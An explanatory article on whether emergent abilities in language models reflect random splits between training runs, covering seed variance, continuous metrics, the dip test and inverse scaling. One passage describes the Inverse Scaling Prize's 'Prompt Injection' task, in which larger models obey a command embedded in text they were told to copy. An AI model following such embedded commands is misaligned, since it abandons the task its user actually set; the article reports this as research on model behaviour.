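The results also depended on how many different sentence structures appeared among the centre-embedded statements. With fewer than five, models applied the hierarchical rule to the structures they had seen and failed on new ones. Training was unstable with 5 to 20 structures, and runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule with 50 or more. Ordinary pretraining text has far more than 50 sentence structures, which gives some reason to expect consistent outcomes for common grammar. A rarer skill with few relevant examples might still fall in the unstable range. Qin and colleagues warn that their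 findings may not carry over to larger models or to models that learn many tasks.

### A split that appears with size

On the addition task, small models failed, medium-sized models split between failure and success, and most of the larger ones succeeded. On question formation, however, the increase in size created a split instead of removing one. Zhao and colleagues' 3-layer models formed one group with an accuracy of about 70 percent, while their 6-layer models formed two groups, at 0 and 100 percent.

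A six-layer model that scores 0 percent has learned the wrong rule and applies it to every sentence, whereas a three-layer model that scores 70 percent probably follows neither rule consistently. The lower score therefore doesn't simply mean that the six-layer model is less capable. A researcher who trained one model at each depth would see accuracy either rise by about 30 points or fall by about 70. Average accuracy over all runs would fall with depth unless at least 70 percent of the six-layer models learned the hierarchical rule.

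This fits the claim that two groups can appear once models have enough capacity. It does not support the claim that the odds of success rise steadily with model size, which would require the share of hierarchical runs to keep growing over several further depths. There is no obvious reason to expect that growth here, since both rules fit the training questions perfectly and extra capacity doesn't by itself favour the correct one.

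### Relearning to answer multiple-choice questions

Zhao and colleagues then used two Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released openly. Pretraining these many times would have cost too much, so every run of a given size started from the same pretrained model. The researchers replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output head with random numbers. The output head turns the model's internal values into probabilities for the next token. They then trained the whole model on a mixture of news articles and practice questions for MMLU.

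When practice questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored close to zero on MMLU. At 10 percent, their scores fell into two groups, one near zero and one at or above 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, every run beat guessing.

A score near zero on a test with four options is much worse than guessing. It means that the model usually doesn't name an option at all. The score is a product of two things:

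score = share of valid answers × accuracy on the valid answers

A model with no knowledge of the subjects can go from 0 to 25 percent just by learning to reply with one of the four letters. If another model learns this and gets 30 percent of its answers right, only 5 of those 30 points reflect knowledge of the subjects. Zhao and colleagues describe the groups similarly, saying that the failed models didn't follow the format, while the successful ones did and some also used knowledge of the subjects.

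The gap between the groups therefore depends on how researchers collect the answers. A common alternative is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the four letters and count the most probable one as its answer. This method records an answer even when the model would have written something else. The failed group would then probably score around 25 percent, close to the weakest members of the successful group.

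The experiment is also weak evidence about luck in pretraining, because all the runs inherited the same lower layers. The smaller model scored 39.5 percent on MMLU before the researchers altered it, so the runs were relearning a skill that the original already had. Independent pretraining runs could vary more, because their lower layers would differ too, or less, because ordinary pretraining never resets the top of a trained network to random values and then retrains it briefly. The design is closer to that of McCoy and colleagues, whose 100 copies of BERT started from the same pretrained weights. Zhao and colleagues call their method a simulation of independent runs and hope that others will repeat the test with models pretrained from scratch.

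With 10 percent practice questions, all the 1.5-billion-parameter models beat guessing, while the smaller models split. This difference may not be due to size alone, because the larger models went through the data five times and the smaller ones only twice. Zhao and colleagues chose these numbers so that each size would stop improving on a set of validation questions, but the larger models still had more practice per question, and more practice also removed the split among the smaller models. According to an appendix, the larger models also formed two groups when the mixture varied. Greater size, longer training or both may have reduced the number of practice questions a model needed, but the larger models' results still depended partly on luck.

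The number of runs is also uncertain. The main text gives 80 for each mixture, while an appendix gives 20, as did an earlier version of the paper. The appendix may refer only to the larger models. Either number is enough to show two well-separated groups, but 80 runs would measure the groups' sizes more precisely. If half the runs succeed, the true success probability could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent with 20 runs, compared with about 39 to 61 percent with 80.

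According to the ICML abstract by Zhao and colleagues, different seeds can produce either smooth or sudden trends on multiple-choice questions, as they do in arithmetic. Scores from only two model sizes can't distinguish a smooth trend from a sudden one, because linearity and breakthroughness both equal 1 for any increase between them, whether it is 2 points or 60.

### Fifty complete pretraining runs

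*PolyPythias* pretrains every model from scratch, with its own initial weights and its own ordering of the text, instead of starting from a shared model. The models have 14, 31, 70, 160 or 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. They all trained on the Pile, which contains about 300 billion tokens of mostly English text.

The researchers measured accuracy on eight tests. On four of them, including a set of difficult science questions called ARC Challenge, models of every size did about as well as guessing. These four tests can't distinguish the three views, because when every model is guessing, scores differ only by luck and all three predict the same narrow spread around chance. A split could appear only on a test where some models had begun to do better than chance.

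On the other four tests, which included easier science questions, accuracy rose with size, and runs of the same size generally had similar scores. The exceptions were two runs with 410 million parameters, both of which had loss spikes (sudden increases in training loss).

The failures of the two Pythia runs showed in the loss and lowered their average score over several tests. Zhao and colleagues describe a different kind of failure, in which an addition model lacks one particular skill but can have almost the same training loss as a successful model. Statistics of the two Pythia runs' weights began to differ from those of the other runs well before their scores suffered, but these statistics reliably predicted the final score only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

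*PolyPythias* defines outliers as runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. This method can catch a single bad run but would miss a more even split. If five of ten runs failed completely and five succeeded, every run would be exactly one standard deviation from the average. If three failed, the failed runs would be about 1.5 standard deviations away. But the paper also plots the range covered by the middle half of the runs, which would have widened noticeably in both cases. A large, fairly even split on these four tests is therefore unlikely.

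### Same score, different answers

Although models of the same size had similar scores, they often got different questions right. *PolyPythias* compared their answers using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means two models always give the same answer, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. By the end of training, kappa between seeds was about 0.5.

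Suppose that two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and each gets 60 right:

| | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 50 |
| Only the first model right | 10 |
| Only the second model right | 10 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 14 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 16 |

The two models have identical scores but give the same answer to only 64 of the 100 questions. If each model picks the four letters equally often, chance agreement is 25 percent, so kappa is (0.64 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.52.

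High agreement doesn't show skill either. Kappa was highest, at about 0.7, after only 1,000 training steps, when the models had barely begun to do better than guessing. The researchers suspect that the models were all choosing the same wrong answers at that stage.

Average scores over many questions can be stable across runs even if luck plays a large part in each answer. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and every run has an independent 60 percent chance of getting each one right. Scores would have a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points, so nearly all runs would score between 57 and 63 percent. Similarly, if a test draws on dozens of skills, runs that had each learned a different selection of them could still get similar scores.

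But the runs could have given different answers without having different skills. On many questions, a small model may assign almost equal probability to two options, and a tiny difference in its weights could decide between them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could group the questions by the skill they require and check whether individual runs get nearly all of a group right or nearly all of it wrong. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* tested single abilities on the same Pythia seeds and found small models that never learned an ability that others of their size had.

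### Ten models with 7 billion parameters

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten much larger models from scratch. Each had 7 billion parameters and the design of Llama 2, a model family from Meta. All ten were trained on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, and only their initial weights differed. Schaeffer and Koyejo, two of the researchers who had called emergent abilities a possible mirage, took part in the work.

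The paper reports the average and standard deviation of the ten final scores. These limit how far any single run could have been from the rest. For a given gap between one run and the average of the others, the standard deviation is smallest when the others all tie. It follows that with n runs

largest possible gap = √n × standard deviation

For ten runs, the gap can be at most about 3.2 standard deviations. The last column below applies this to some of the published results, all of which are in percentage points:

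| Test | Score for guessing | Average score | Standard deviation | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 25 | 70.1 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 25 | 39.7 | 0.87 | 2.8 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0 | 11.9 | 1.75 | 5.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0 | 4.1 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| MMLU, choosing a letter | 25 | 25.9 | 0.49 | 1.5 |
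| MMLU, cloze version | 25 | 37.5 | 0.12 | 0.4 |

The results on every test rule out a split like the one in addition. Even on HumanEval, where the limit is loosest, 5.5 points is only nine of the 164 problems. The small standard deviations don't support the reading of Zhao and colleagues, who have cited this work as a sign that performance on unfamiliar tests can vary widely between runs even at larger scales.

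These results don't refute the account of Zhao and colleagues either, which predicts two groups only near a breakthrough. The HellaSwag scores were far above chance in every run, while the GSM8K scores were still very low. On the standard form of MMLU, all ten models scored at chance.

In the standard form, the prompt lists four lettered options and the model must answer with a letter. The cloze version leaves out the letters, and the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to the text of each option. The same models scored 37.5 percent on the cloze version, so they could evidently identify some of the answers but couldn't connect them to letters. The failed Qwen models had a different difficulty, since they often didn't choose an option at all. Madaan and colleagues' models could not fail in that way because the researchers took the most probable of the four letters as the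 answer.

Madaan and colleagues also trained one 13-billion-parameter model for longer. After about 800 billion tokens, its score on standard MMLU jumped, both in accuracy and in the probability it gave to the correct answer. It then overtook the model's score on the cloze version. The ten repeated runs had stopped at about a quarter of that many tokens, before the jump, so only one run went through it.

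Continuing the ten runs to 800 billion tokens would take a little under four times as much computation, and it might not be enough. Du and colleagues tied the jump on MMLU to a certain loss, and found that smaller models need more text to reach the same loss. A split in the results could also come from differences in timing. If one run would jump at 700 billion tokens and another at 900 billion, stopping at 800 billion would make them look like a success and a failure. The researchers would need to keep training the apparent failures to find out whether they lacked the ability or were only late.

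### Other repeated runs

More recent experiments have used smaller models or fewer seeds. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. On tests where scores varied more between runs, they also varied more among the last checkpoints of a single run. The researchers therefore use the variation between checkpoints to measure noise, since this requires only one training run.

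This is reasonable for small random differences but could miss a split. A model in the failed group may score close to zero at every late checkpoint, and those scores would not show that another seed would have succeeded. If many tests had produced such splits, the close relationship between the two kinds of variation would probably not have held. But one or two exceptions among the 30 tests that Heineman and colleagues study might not have disturbed it.

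*DataDecide* (2025) covers many more recipes, with models of up to 1 billion parameters trained on 25 text collections using three seeds. Rankings of the collections at 150 million parameters correctly predicted about 80 percent of the pairwise comparisons at 1 billion. Luck can't have dominated these scores, because the small models would then have predicted little better than chance. But three seeds are too few to look for splits within any one recipe, since all three runs would succeed about half the time even if one run in five failed on average.

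Allen-Zhu found that chance alone could change accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. These models all did no better than guessing on a simple test of two-step reasoning. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, says that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asks when those others were born. As with the four hardest tests in *PolyPythias*, this result may mean that the models were too small or had trained too little, and we can't tell from it whether runs would split at the point where some begin to succeed.

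*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three ordinary pretraining runs of a 3-billion-parameter model, with average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 percent over a set of tasks. The runs differed by as much as 1.6 points on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. That is more than the 0.5-point spread in the averages, but far less than the gap between 0 and 100 percent in question formation.

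The largest model with any sign of a split had 35 billion parameters, but only its fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that follows pretraining, was repeated. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model. Two scored close to 76 percent and the third scored 68.7. The paper interprets this as an occasional failure that affects about one run in three. With one failure in three runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent, and three scores are too few to establish that the runs fall into two groups.

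In these experiments, overall test scores usually differ by a few points at most between runs of models with a billion or more parameters trained from scratch. None of the experiments tested a single ability near its breakthrough across enough repeated runs to show whether the runs split. Cost is a large part of the reason. *Pythia* (2023) considered training several copies of each of its models, but estimated that 25 seeds would take about $10 million of computation, and trained one copy of each instead.

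## Whether the split survives a continuous metric

Zhao and colleagues first saw two groups of runs in exact-match scores. The scoring rule might have created these groups, just as Schaeffer and colleagues think it creates the jumps. In *Distributional Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), an earlier version of the ICML paper, Zhao, Qin and colleagues raised this possibility and rescored their models with continuous metrics. The runs mostly still fell into separate groups, more clearly on some tasks than on others.

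### How exact match can split a single group

Suppose that ten counting models share one weak point, a step where each model divides nearly all its probability between the right token and one wrong token. They give the right token these probabilities:

0.30, 0.38, 0.43, 0.46, 0.49, 0.51, 0.54, 0.57, 0.62, 0.70

Suppose the probabilities that ten training runs assign to the correct token at one step form a single group, with most near the middle. A model that always writes its most probable token gets the step wrong at 0.49 and right at 0.51. If the step is about equally hard in every test problem, five of the runs score close to 0 percent and the other five close to 100. A histogram of the scores would show two groups with nothing between them, although the two middle runs assign almost the same probability to the correct token.

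*In search of noise-induced bimodality* (Kim and Sauro, 2012) discusses the same effect in cells that respond to a signal only above a threshold. In the paper's simulations, the distribution of the signal across cells had one peak. The distribution of responses also had one peak when the signal varied little from cell to cell, but could have two or three when it varied more. Likewise, exact match splits a single group of runs only if they differ enough to fall on both sides of the cutoff.

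### Scoring the worst token

Zhao and colleagues needed a score that was continuous but, like exact match, would still register a single bad token. For every token of a correct answer, they calculated the model's loss, given the correct tokens before it. They kept only the largest loss in each answer and averaged these over the test problems:

error = average over problems of max(−log p)

Here p is the probability of a correct token, and the maximum is over the tokens in one answer. Lower scores are better.

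If a model gives the four tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.51 and 0.99, the largest loss is −log 0.51, or 0.67. If the 0.51 falls to 0.49, the largest loss rises only to 0.71, but exact match can drop from 1 to 0. A different token may come to have the largest loss as the probabilities change, but the two tokens' losses are equal when they swap places, so the largest loss doesn't jump.

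The researchers also used a companion score based on the smallest probability in each answer:

score = average over problems of min(p)

On a single problem, the two scores are equivalent, because the largest loss is −log of the smallest probability. But their averages across problems can respond very differently to the same change. If a model's smallest probability is 0.9 on half the problems and 0.01 on the other half, its average smallest probability is about 0.46 and its average largest loss is 2.36. If the 0.01 drops to 0.0001, the average smallest probability falls only to 0.45, but the average largest loss nearly doubles, to 4.66.

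Neither score necessarily produces a gap between successes and failures. When a model writes a wrong token, the correct token had a probability of at most 0.5, so its loss was at least 0.69. But a model can also answer correctly with a largest loss close to 0.69, so a failed run and a successful one can have nearly the same score. The ten counting models would have largest losses between 0.36 and 1.20, with no gap in the middle. If real runs show a wide gap, exact match's cutoff can't be the cause.

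### Addition is clearer than counting

Zhao and colleagues found that the addition models still formed two clear groups at the sizes where they had split on exact match. This held for both the largest loss and the smallest probability, so the split doesn't depend on taking logarithms.

The failed counting runs, about a quarter of the total, had scores scattered over a wide range. Counting models may fail in several ways or to different degrees, or the failures may be the long tail of a single group. Zhao and colleagues write in their ICML abstract that their observations hold under continuous loss metrics, but the counting results support this less well than the addition results do.

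A defender of the metric view could also object to the choice of score because the largest loss, though continuous, still lets one bad token determine the result for the whole answer. Schaeffer and colleagues recommended measures such as edit distance, which give credit for every correct token.

Zhao and colleagues avoided averaging over tokens because it can hide rare errors. Suppose one model gives 59 of the 60 tokens in an answer a probability of 0.999 and the last one a probability of 0.001, while a second model gives all 60 a probability of 0.89. Both have an average loss of about 0.12 per token, but the first model gets the answer wrong and the second gets it right. The largest loss on any single token distinguishes them, since it is 6.9 for the first model and 0.12 for the second.

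The worst token is therefore the better guide to whether a model can do the whole task. But the objection matters when asking how much the failed models differ from the successful ones, because a failed model might get almost every step right and go wrong at one kind of step. Average loss and edit distance for the same runs would show whether the two groups differ throughout their answers or only at a few tokens.

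### Hartigan's dip test

The number of peaks visible in a histogram or smoothed curve depends on the width of the bars or the amount of smoothing. For the language tasks, Zhao and colleagues therefore used the statistical test from *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985), which requires neither choice.

The test starts from a cumulative curve, F(x), which gives the share of runs with a score of x or less. If the scores have a single peak, the curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. If they have two, it flattens out between the peaks and then steepens again. The dip measures how far the curve is from the closest curve, G, that a single peak could produce:

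dip = min over G of max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

For two perfectly tight groups, the dip statistic is half the smaller group's share of the runs. It is 0.25 when the runs split evenly but only 0.05 when the smaller group has one run in ten, so the test can easily miss a rare kind of failure.

Researchers judge whether a dip is larger than chance would produce by drawing many random samples of the same size from a flat distribution, in which every score within a range is equally likely. The p-value is the share of these samples with a dip at least as large as the observed one. In large samples, a flat distribution tends to produce bigger dips than other single-peaked distributions do. According to *Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS* (2018), this makes the test conservative, or less likely to reject a single peak.

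The test is also weak when there are few runs. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports ten training runs with peaks near 0.09 and 0.80, and four of the runs are in the lower group. Even with such a wide gap, the p-value was 0.07, above the usual cutoff of 0.05, though the paper counts it as evidence against a single peak.

With very many runs, the test can instead be too sensitive. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025) warn in *Z-Dip* that in large samples it can reject a single peak because of trivial irregularities, and that it gives a yes-or-no result without measuring how strong the split is. The dip also doesn't depend on the distance between the groups. Two tight groups at 40 and 42 percent have the same dip as two at 0 and 100 percent, so a small p-value doesn't show that the difference matters in practice.

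### Multiple-choice questions and grammar

Zhao and colleagues applied the test to the Qwen models with 0.5 billion parameters whose training mixture contained 10 percent MMLU practice questions. They measured negative log-likelihood, the model's loss on the correct answer. The runs still formed separate groups, and the dip test gave a p-value below 0.001.

They found the same for six-layer question-formation models trained on 90 percent hierarchy-inducing data, using questions where the linear rule gives the wrong answer. They call that split statistically significant but give no p-value.

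The objection about worst tokens also doesn't apply to the MMLU result, because each answer is a single letter, with no other tokens to average over. Du and colleagues found a turning point under the Brier score, but they used only one run at each size, so they couldn't have seen a split between runs of the same size.

Rejecting a single peak leaves open how many groups there are and what separates them. On MMLU, the loss has two parts:

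loss = −log(probability of answering with any of the four letters) − log(correct letter's share of that probability)

Suppose a model assigns the four letters a combined probability of 1 percent, divided equally. The correct letter gets 0.25 percent, for a loss of about 6.0. A model that always answers with a letter but has learned nothing about the subject assigns the correct one 25 percent, for a loss of 1.4. If it learns enough to assign the correct letter 40 percent, its loss falls to 0.9. Learning the format lowers the loss by 4.6, while learning about the subject lowers it by only 0.5.

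A split in MMLU loss could therefore be almost entirely a split in format, as the accuracy results also suggested. To test whether knowledge splits too, researchers could calculate the second part of the loss separately for each run and apply the dip test to it.

The dip test also can't establish the stronger claim in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that models of a given size "reliably solve a task or fail entirely". Question formation fits that description best, because scores of 0 and 100 percent correspond to two known rules. On MMLU, a model in the better group may still get most questions wrong.

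### Groups that accuracy had hidden

Zhao and colleagues found that, in some cases, a continuous metric separated models that a cruder one had grouped together. With 5 percent practice questions, most of the smaller Qwen models had accuracy close to zero, but their losses fell into separate clusters. On the simplest version of the metric view, a continuous metric should instead merge groups that a cruder one had separated.

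Accuracy can hide such differences because it doesn't measure how close a model came to answering correctly. Suppose one failed model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.25 percent and another gives it 0.00025 percent. Both write something else and score zero, but their losses are about 6.0 and 12.9.

It isn't clear how much these clusters mean, because a log scale stretches differences between very small probabilities. On an ordinary probability scale, the two models are less than 0.3 percentage points apart and would look the same. Kim and Sauro show that a log scale can produce two peaks from data that have one peak, or barely two, on an ordinary scale.

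The difference between the two models is still real, since repeated sampling would produce the correct letter about once in 400 attempts from one and once in 400,000 from the other. But neither model can do the task in any useful sense, so clusters among failed runs are not evidence of a split between success and failure. The split with 10 percent practice questions is better supported because it appears in both accuracy and loss.

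The larger Qwen models, with 1.5 billion parameters, also formed clusters in loss that had not been visible in accuracy. In *Distributional Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues had found that these models' accuracy improved fairly continuously as the share of practice questions rose from 0.01 to 0.5 percent, apparently because some models used the answer format on only part of the test. They suspected that even a few practice questions could draw out an ability the larger model already had. The later clusters in loss are compatible with this, but they come from only 20 seeds and may partly reflect the log scale.

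### Training loss forms one group

For comparison, Zhao and colleagues plotted the language models' training loss across 80 seeds. It formed one smooth, nearly symmetric peak, while the loss on MMLU formed irregular clusters. They conclude that the clusters are linked to emergent tasks and do not merely reflect ordinary variation in how well runs fit their training data.

The comparison shows that a logarithmic loss doesn't by itself split runs into groups. But a single peak in training loss across runs is weak evidence that the split is special to emergent tasks, because averaging over many tokens would hide a split in a few of them. If answer letters made up one in every 1,000 training tokens, a gap of 4.6 in the loss on those letters would change the average by less than 0.005, which ordinary variation between runs could easily hide. A fairer comparison would check whether runs form a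 single group when measured by their loss on another specific task, one where scores rise smoothly with scale.

### Where the metric argument still holds

The experiments are evidence against the view that the metric alone explains the results on addition, MMLU and question formation. Schaeffer and colleagues derived their curves from a single loss at each model size, but on these tasks the losses of same-size models fell into separate groups. A smoother score wouldn't remove this split, because it is already present in the models' probabilities.

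All-or-nothing scores can also mislead in histograms of training runs, so researchers who find two peaks in exact-match accuracy should rescore the same runs, preferably on both a probability scale and a log scale.

The metric may also still be the better explanation for GPT-3's jump in arithmetic. If the jump had come from a failed run at one size and a successful run at the next, edit distance should probably have jumped too, unless the failed model got nearly every digit right. But edit distance improved gradually, at least in the one run that Schaeffer and colleagues tested at each size.

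## Why the average can fall while successful runs improve

Scores sometimes fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling, or fall and then recover, which they call U-shaped scaling. Zhao and colleagues found a U-shaped curve in their counting experiment and traced it to the odds that a run would succeed. As the models got wider, fewer runs learned to count through long lists, but the average score of the runs that did learn kept rising. If language models behave the same way, a large model that learns a task may still do it well even when the average score falls with scale.

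### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. Entrants submitted results from GPT-3 models. The organisers then tried the tasks on other model families, including private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to check that the decline wasn't limited to GPT-3. They received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11. People found the tasks easy, agreeing with the answer key at least 98 percent of the time on every task.

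In a task called Memo Trap, the model has to end the quote "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy", and its options are "heavy" and "fonder". Larger models chose "fonder" more often. In most model families, accuracy fell steadily with scale, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model.

Another task, Modus Tollens, tests a simple deduction. For example, if John has a pet, then he has a dog, and he doesn't have a dog, does it follow that he doesn't have a pet? Small models scored close to 100 percent, while larger ones scored close to 0. But the right answer to every question in the set is "Yes", so a small model that answers "Yes" every time gets a perfect score without any logic. The fall is therefore poor evidence that larger models had lost the ability to reason.

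McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes of inverse scaling. Larger models memorize their training text better and may repeat it even when instructed to write something else, as in Memo Trap. They may also imitate human mistakes more closely, which could explain Modus Tollens, a deduction people often get wrong. Some tasks contain an easier task that a model can solve instead of the real one. In others, the solved examples in the prompt are correct but suggest the wrong rule. The researchers inferred these causes from the content of the tasks and the shape of the curves, and did not test them directly.

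All-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation, because one of the winning tasks was scored by loss. In Prompt Injection, a model must copy or capitalise a sentence even if it contains a command, such as to list the Seven Dwarves. Loss improved as training computation rose to about 10²¹ operations, then got worse. McKenzie and colleagues think the smallest models couldn't copy reliably, somewhat larger ones could, and the largest began to follow the command instead.

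### Curves that turn back up

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters on the 11 tasks. The largest was trained with about four and a half times as much computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, scores fell and then rose again on six tasks, kept falling on four, and improved throughout on one. Adding one solved example to the prompt made the four declining curves U-shaped or flat.

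Wei and colleagues explain the U shape by proposing that each task contains a distractor task, which is easier than the real one and leads to the wrong answer. NeQA, a contest task made of negated questions, shows how this could work. In one question, the model must choose whether a beagle is not a type of "dog" or not a type of "pigeon". A small model can't handle the format, so it guesses and scores about 50 percent. A medium-sized model has learned that beagles are dogs but ignores the "not", so it chooses "dog" and scores below 50 percent. A model that can also handle negation chooses "pigeon", and scores recover.

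Scores well below chance support this account. A model with no grasp of the questions would score about 50 percent, so a model that scores well below that must be choosing wrong answers for a systematic reason. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an MMLU question about where heat doesn't flow from. Small models put most confidence in the option that would be right without the word "doesn't".

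But Wei and colleagues call their hypothesis speculative and did not test it. They note that measuring models' performance on the distractor task alone would be an imperfect test, since skill at that task might also help with the real one. The recovery was also often weak. On several tasks the largest PaLM model did no better than the smallest, and on NeQA even the best was near chance.

Each curve also comes from four models, with one training run at each size. Because every test used the same four models, the six U-shaped curves aren't independent findings, and one unusually poor run at a middle size could have distorted several of them.

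### Inverse scaling in 2026

The contest models are now old, but newer models still show inverse scaling on some tasks. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models from four families of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They divided eight standard benchmarks into narrow categories, such as organic chemistry or jigsaw puzzles, and compared every pair of models within each family. The smaller model got at least five more questions right in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6 percent. The larger one was ahead in about 75 percent.

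Most of these reversals are local dips. Between the smallest and largest models in a family, the smaller model scored at least five questions higher in only 9 of 666 comparisons. Where a family had a reversal in some category, its scores usually fluctuated as model size increased, and only 13 percent of the curves fell consistently.

Some dips are large. In the Molmo 2 family, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 79.3 percent of the jigsaw questions, while the 8-billion-parameter model solved 58.7 percent. Other dips may be mostly noise. On questions about the mechanics of materials, eight InternVL models scored 27.6, 48.3, 44.8, 31.0, 51.7, 58.6, 62.1 and 27.6 percent, in order of model size. All eight scores are consistent with a test of only 29 questions, where sampling error alone would be about 9 points. Tested individually, 133 of the 375 reversals are statistically significant at the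 5 percent level, without correcting for the thousands of comparisons.

Saxena and colleagues found 13 categories with reversals in at least three of the four families, which suggests that something about those tasks makes larger models do worse. But they had only one released model of each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from luck. Models in the same family can also differ in their training data and in the component that processes images.

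Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that small text-only models did better than large ones on 115 of 1,485 benchmark questions. Asking for brief answers reduced the gap on these questions by about two thirds, so much of the gap depended on the prompt. Hakim selected the 115 questions by their results, so some would have been included by chance.

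### The counting curve

None of these comparisons can show whether the odds of success changed, because that requires many runs of the same recipe. The counting experiment includes such repeated runs. When Zhao and colleagues varied the width of the counting models, they kept the depth at four layers.

As width grew, average accuracy fell and then recovered, and so did the share of runs that scored above 50 percent, the cutoff for success. The average score of the successful runs rose throughout.

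With more layers, by contrast, the average score, the share of successful runs and the average among those runs all rose, much as they had on the addition task. So whether a larger model has better odds of success can depend on how the developer enlarged it.

The recovery may have been less gradual than the decline. The distribution of scores, compared using the Wasserstein distance, changed slowly between the intermediate widths but suddenly at the bottom of the U. This fits poorly with the idea that the odds always shift gradually, though eight widths are too few to show how sharp the change was.

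### A worked illustration

The numbers in this table are invented. Failed runs always score 0.05, and the last column follows from the mixture formula for the mean:

| Width | Chance of success | Average of successful runs | Average of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.465 |
| Wide | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

At medium width, for example, the average is 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.465.

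Between the narrow and medium models, the overall average falls by 0.185, although successful runs improve by 0.08. One way to separate the two effects is to multiply the change in the odds by the typical gap between success and failure, and the change in successful scores by the typical chance of success:

effect of the odds = (0.5 − 0.8) × 0.79 = −0.237

effect of better successful runs = (0.88 − 0.80) × 0.65 = +0.052

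Here 0.79 is the gap between successful and failed runs, averaged over the two widths, and 0.65 is the average chance of success. The two effects add up to −0.185.

The odds don't have to fall this far for the average to go down. If successful medium-width runs score 0.88, the average drops below the narrow models' 0.65 whenever the chance of success is below about 0.72.

If only one model is trained at each width, there is a 36 percent chance (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9) that only the medium model fails, which gives a much deeper U than the one in the averages. There is also a 36 percent chance that all three succeed, in which case the scores show no sign of inverse scaling.

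### Do successful runs really improve?

Selection could partly explain why the average of the successful runs rises. A run that drops below the cutoff no longer counts towards that average, so losing the weaker successes can raise it even if no run improves.

Suppose that, of ten narrow models, five score 0.95, three score 0.60 and two score 0.05. Of ten wider models, five score 0.95, three score 0.40 and two score 0.05. With a cutoff of 0.5, the share of successes falls from 80 to 50 percent, and the average successful score rises from 0.82 to 0.95. Yet if each group is ranked by score, no wider model beats the narrow model at the same rank, and three score lower.

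The most direct check, following each run from one width to the next, isn't possible because sharing a seed doesn't link runs at different widths.

Researchers could instead compare the same share of runs at every width. If at least 40 percent of runs succeed at each width, they could average the best 40 percent of all 250 runs. In the example with ten models, the best 40 percent score 0.95 at both widths, so there was no improvement. This test is demanding because the best 40 percent includes only the strongest successful runs where success is common, but nearly all successful runs where it is rare. If this average still rose while the odds of success fell, the loss of weaker runs couldn't explain the rise.

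The average score of the failed runs would be another useful check. In the same example, it rises from 0.05 to 0.26 because the three middling models now count as failures. If the failed counting runs scored equally badly at every width, few runs could have fallen just below the cutoff. But weaker runs might still have collapsed completely, so comparing a fixed share of runs at each width is the better check. Zhao and colleagues already have the scores, so neither check needs new training.

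The published curves give one reason to doubt that selection fully explains the rise in the average of the successful runs. That average kept rising while the share of successes recovered. If it had risen only because weaker runs dropped out, it should have fallen when those runs returned. Selection could still explain the earlier part of the curve, where the share of successes was falling. This part matters most for the claim about inverse scaling.

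### Why did wider models fail more often?

Splitting the average into the odds of success and the performance of successful runs shows that the decline comes from the odds. The main puzzle is why the odds fell, and even a real improvement among successful runs wouldn't explain that.

Other experiments give reason to expect the opposite. Edelman and colleagues found that wider networks succeeded more often, apparently because they had more chances of a lucky starting point. Zhao and colleagues widened their models by adding attention heads, and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found that extra heads helped small transformers learn artificial tasks. In the same paper, all ten Pythia runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned a repetition task, while some of the smaller models never did.

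Poor tuning is one possible explanation, because Zhao and colleagues used the same learning rate at every width, and wide networks often need a lower one. But an excessively high learning rate alone should have hurt the widest models most, and the group of failures disappeared in those models. An earlier version of the paper suggests that competing solutions can produce a U-shaped curve, but it doesn't identify which solutions competed in the counting models.

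### Repeated runs of the contest tasks

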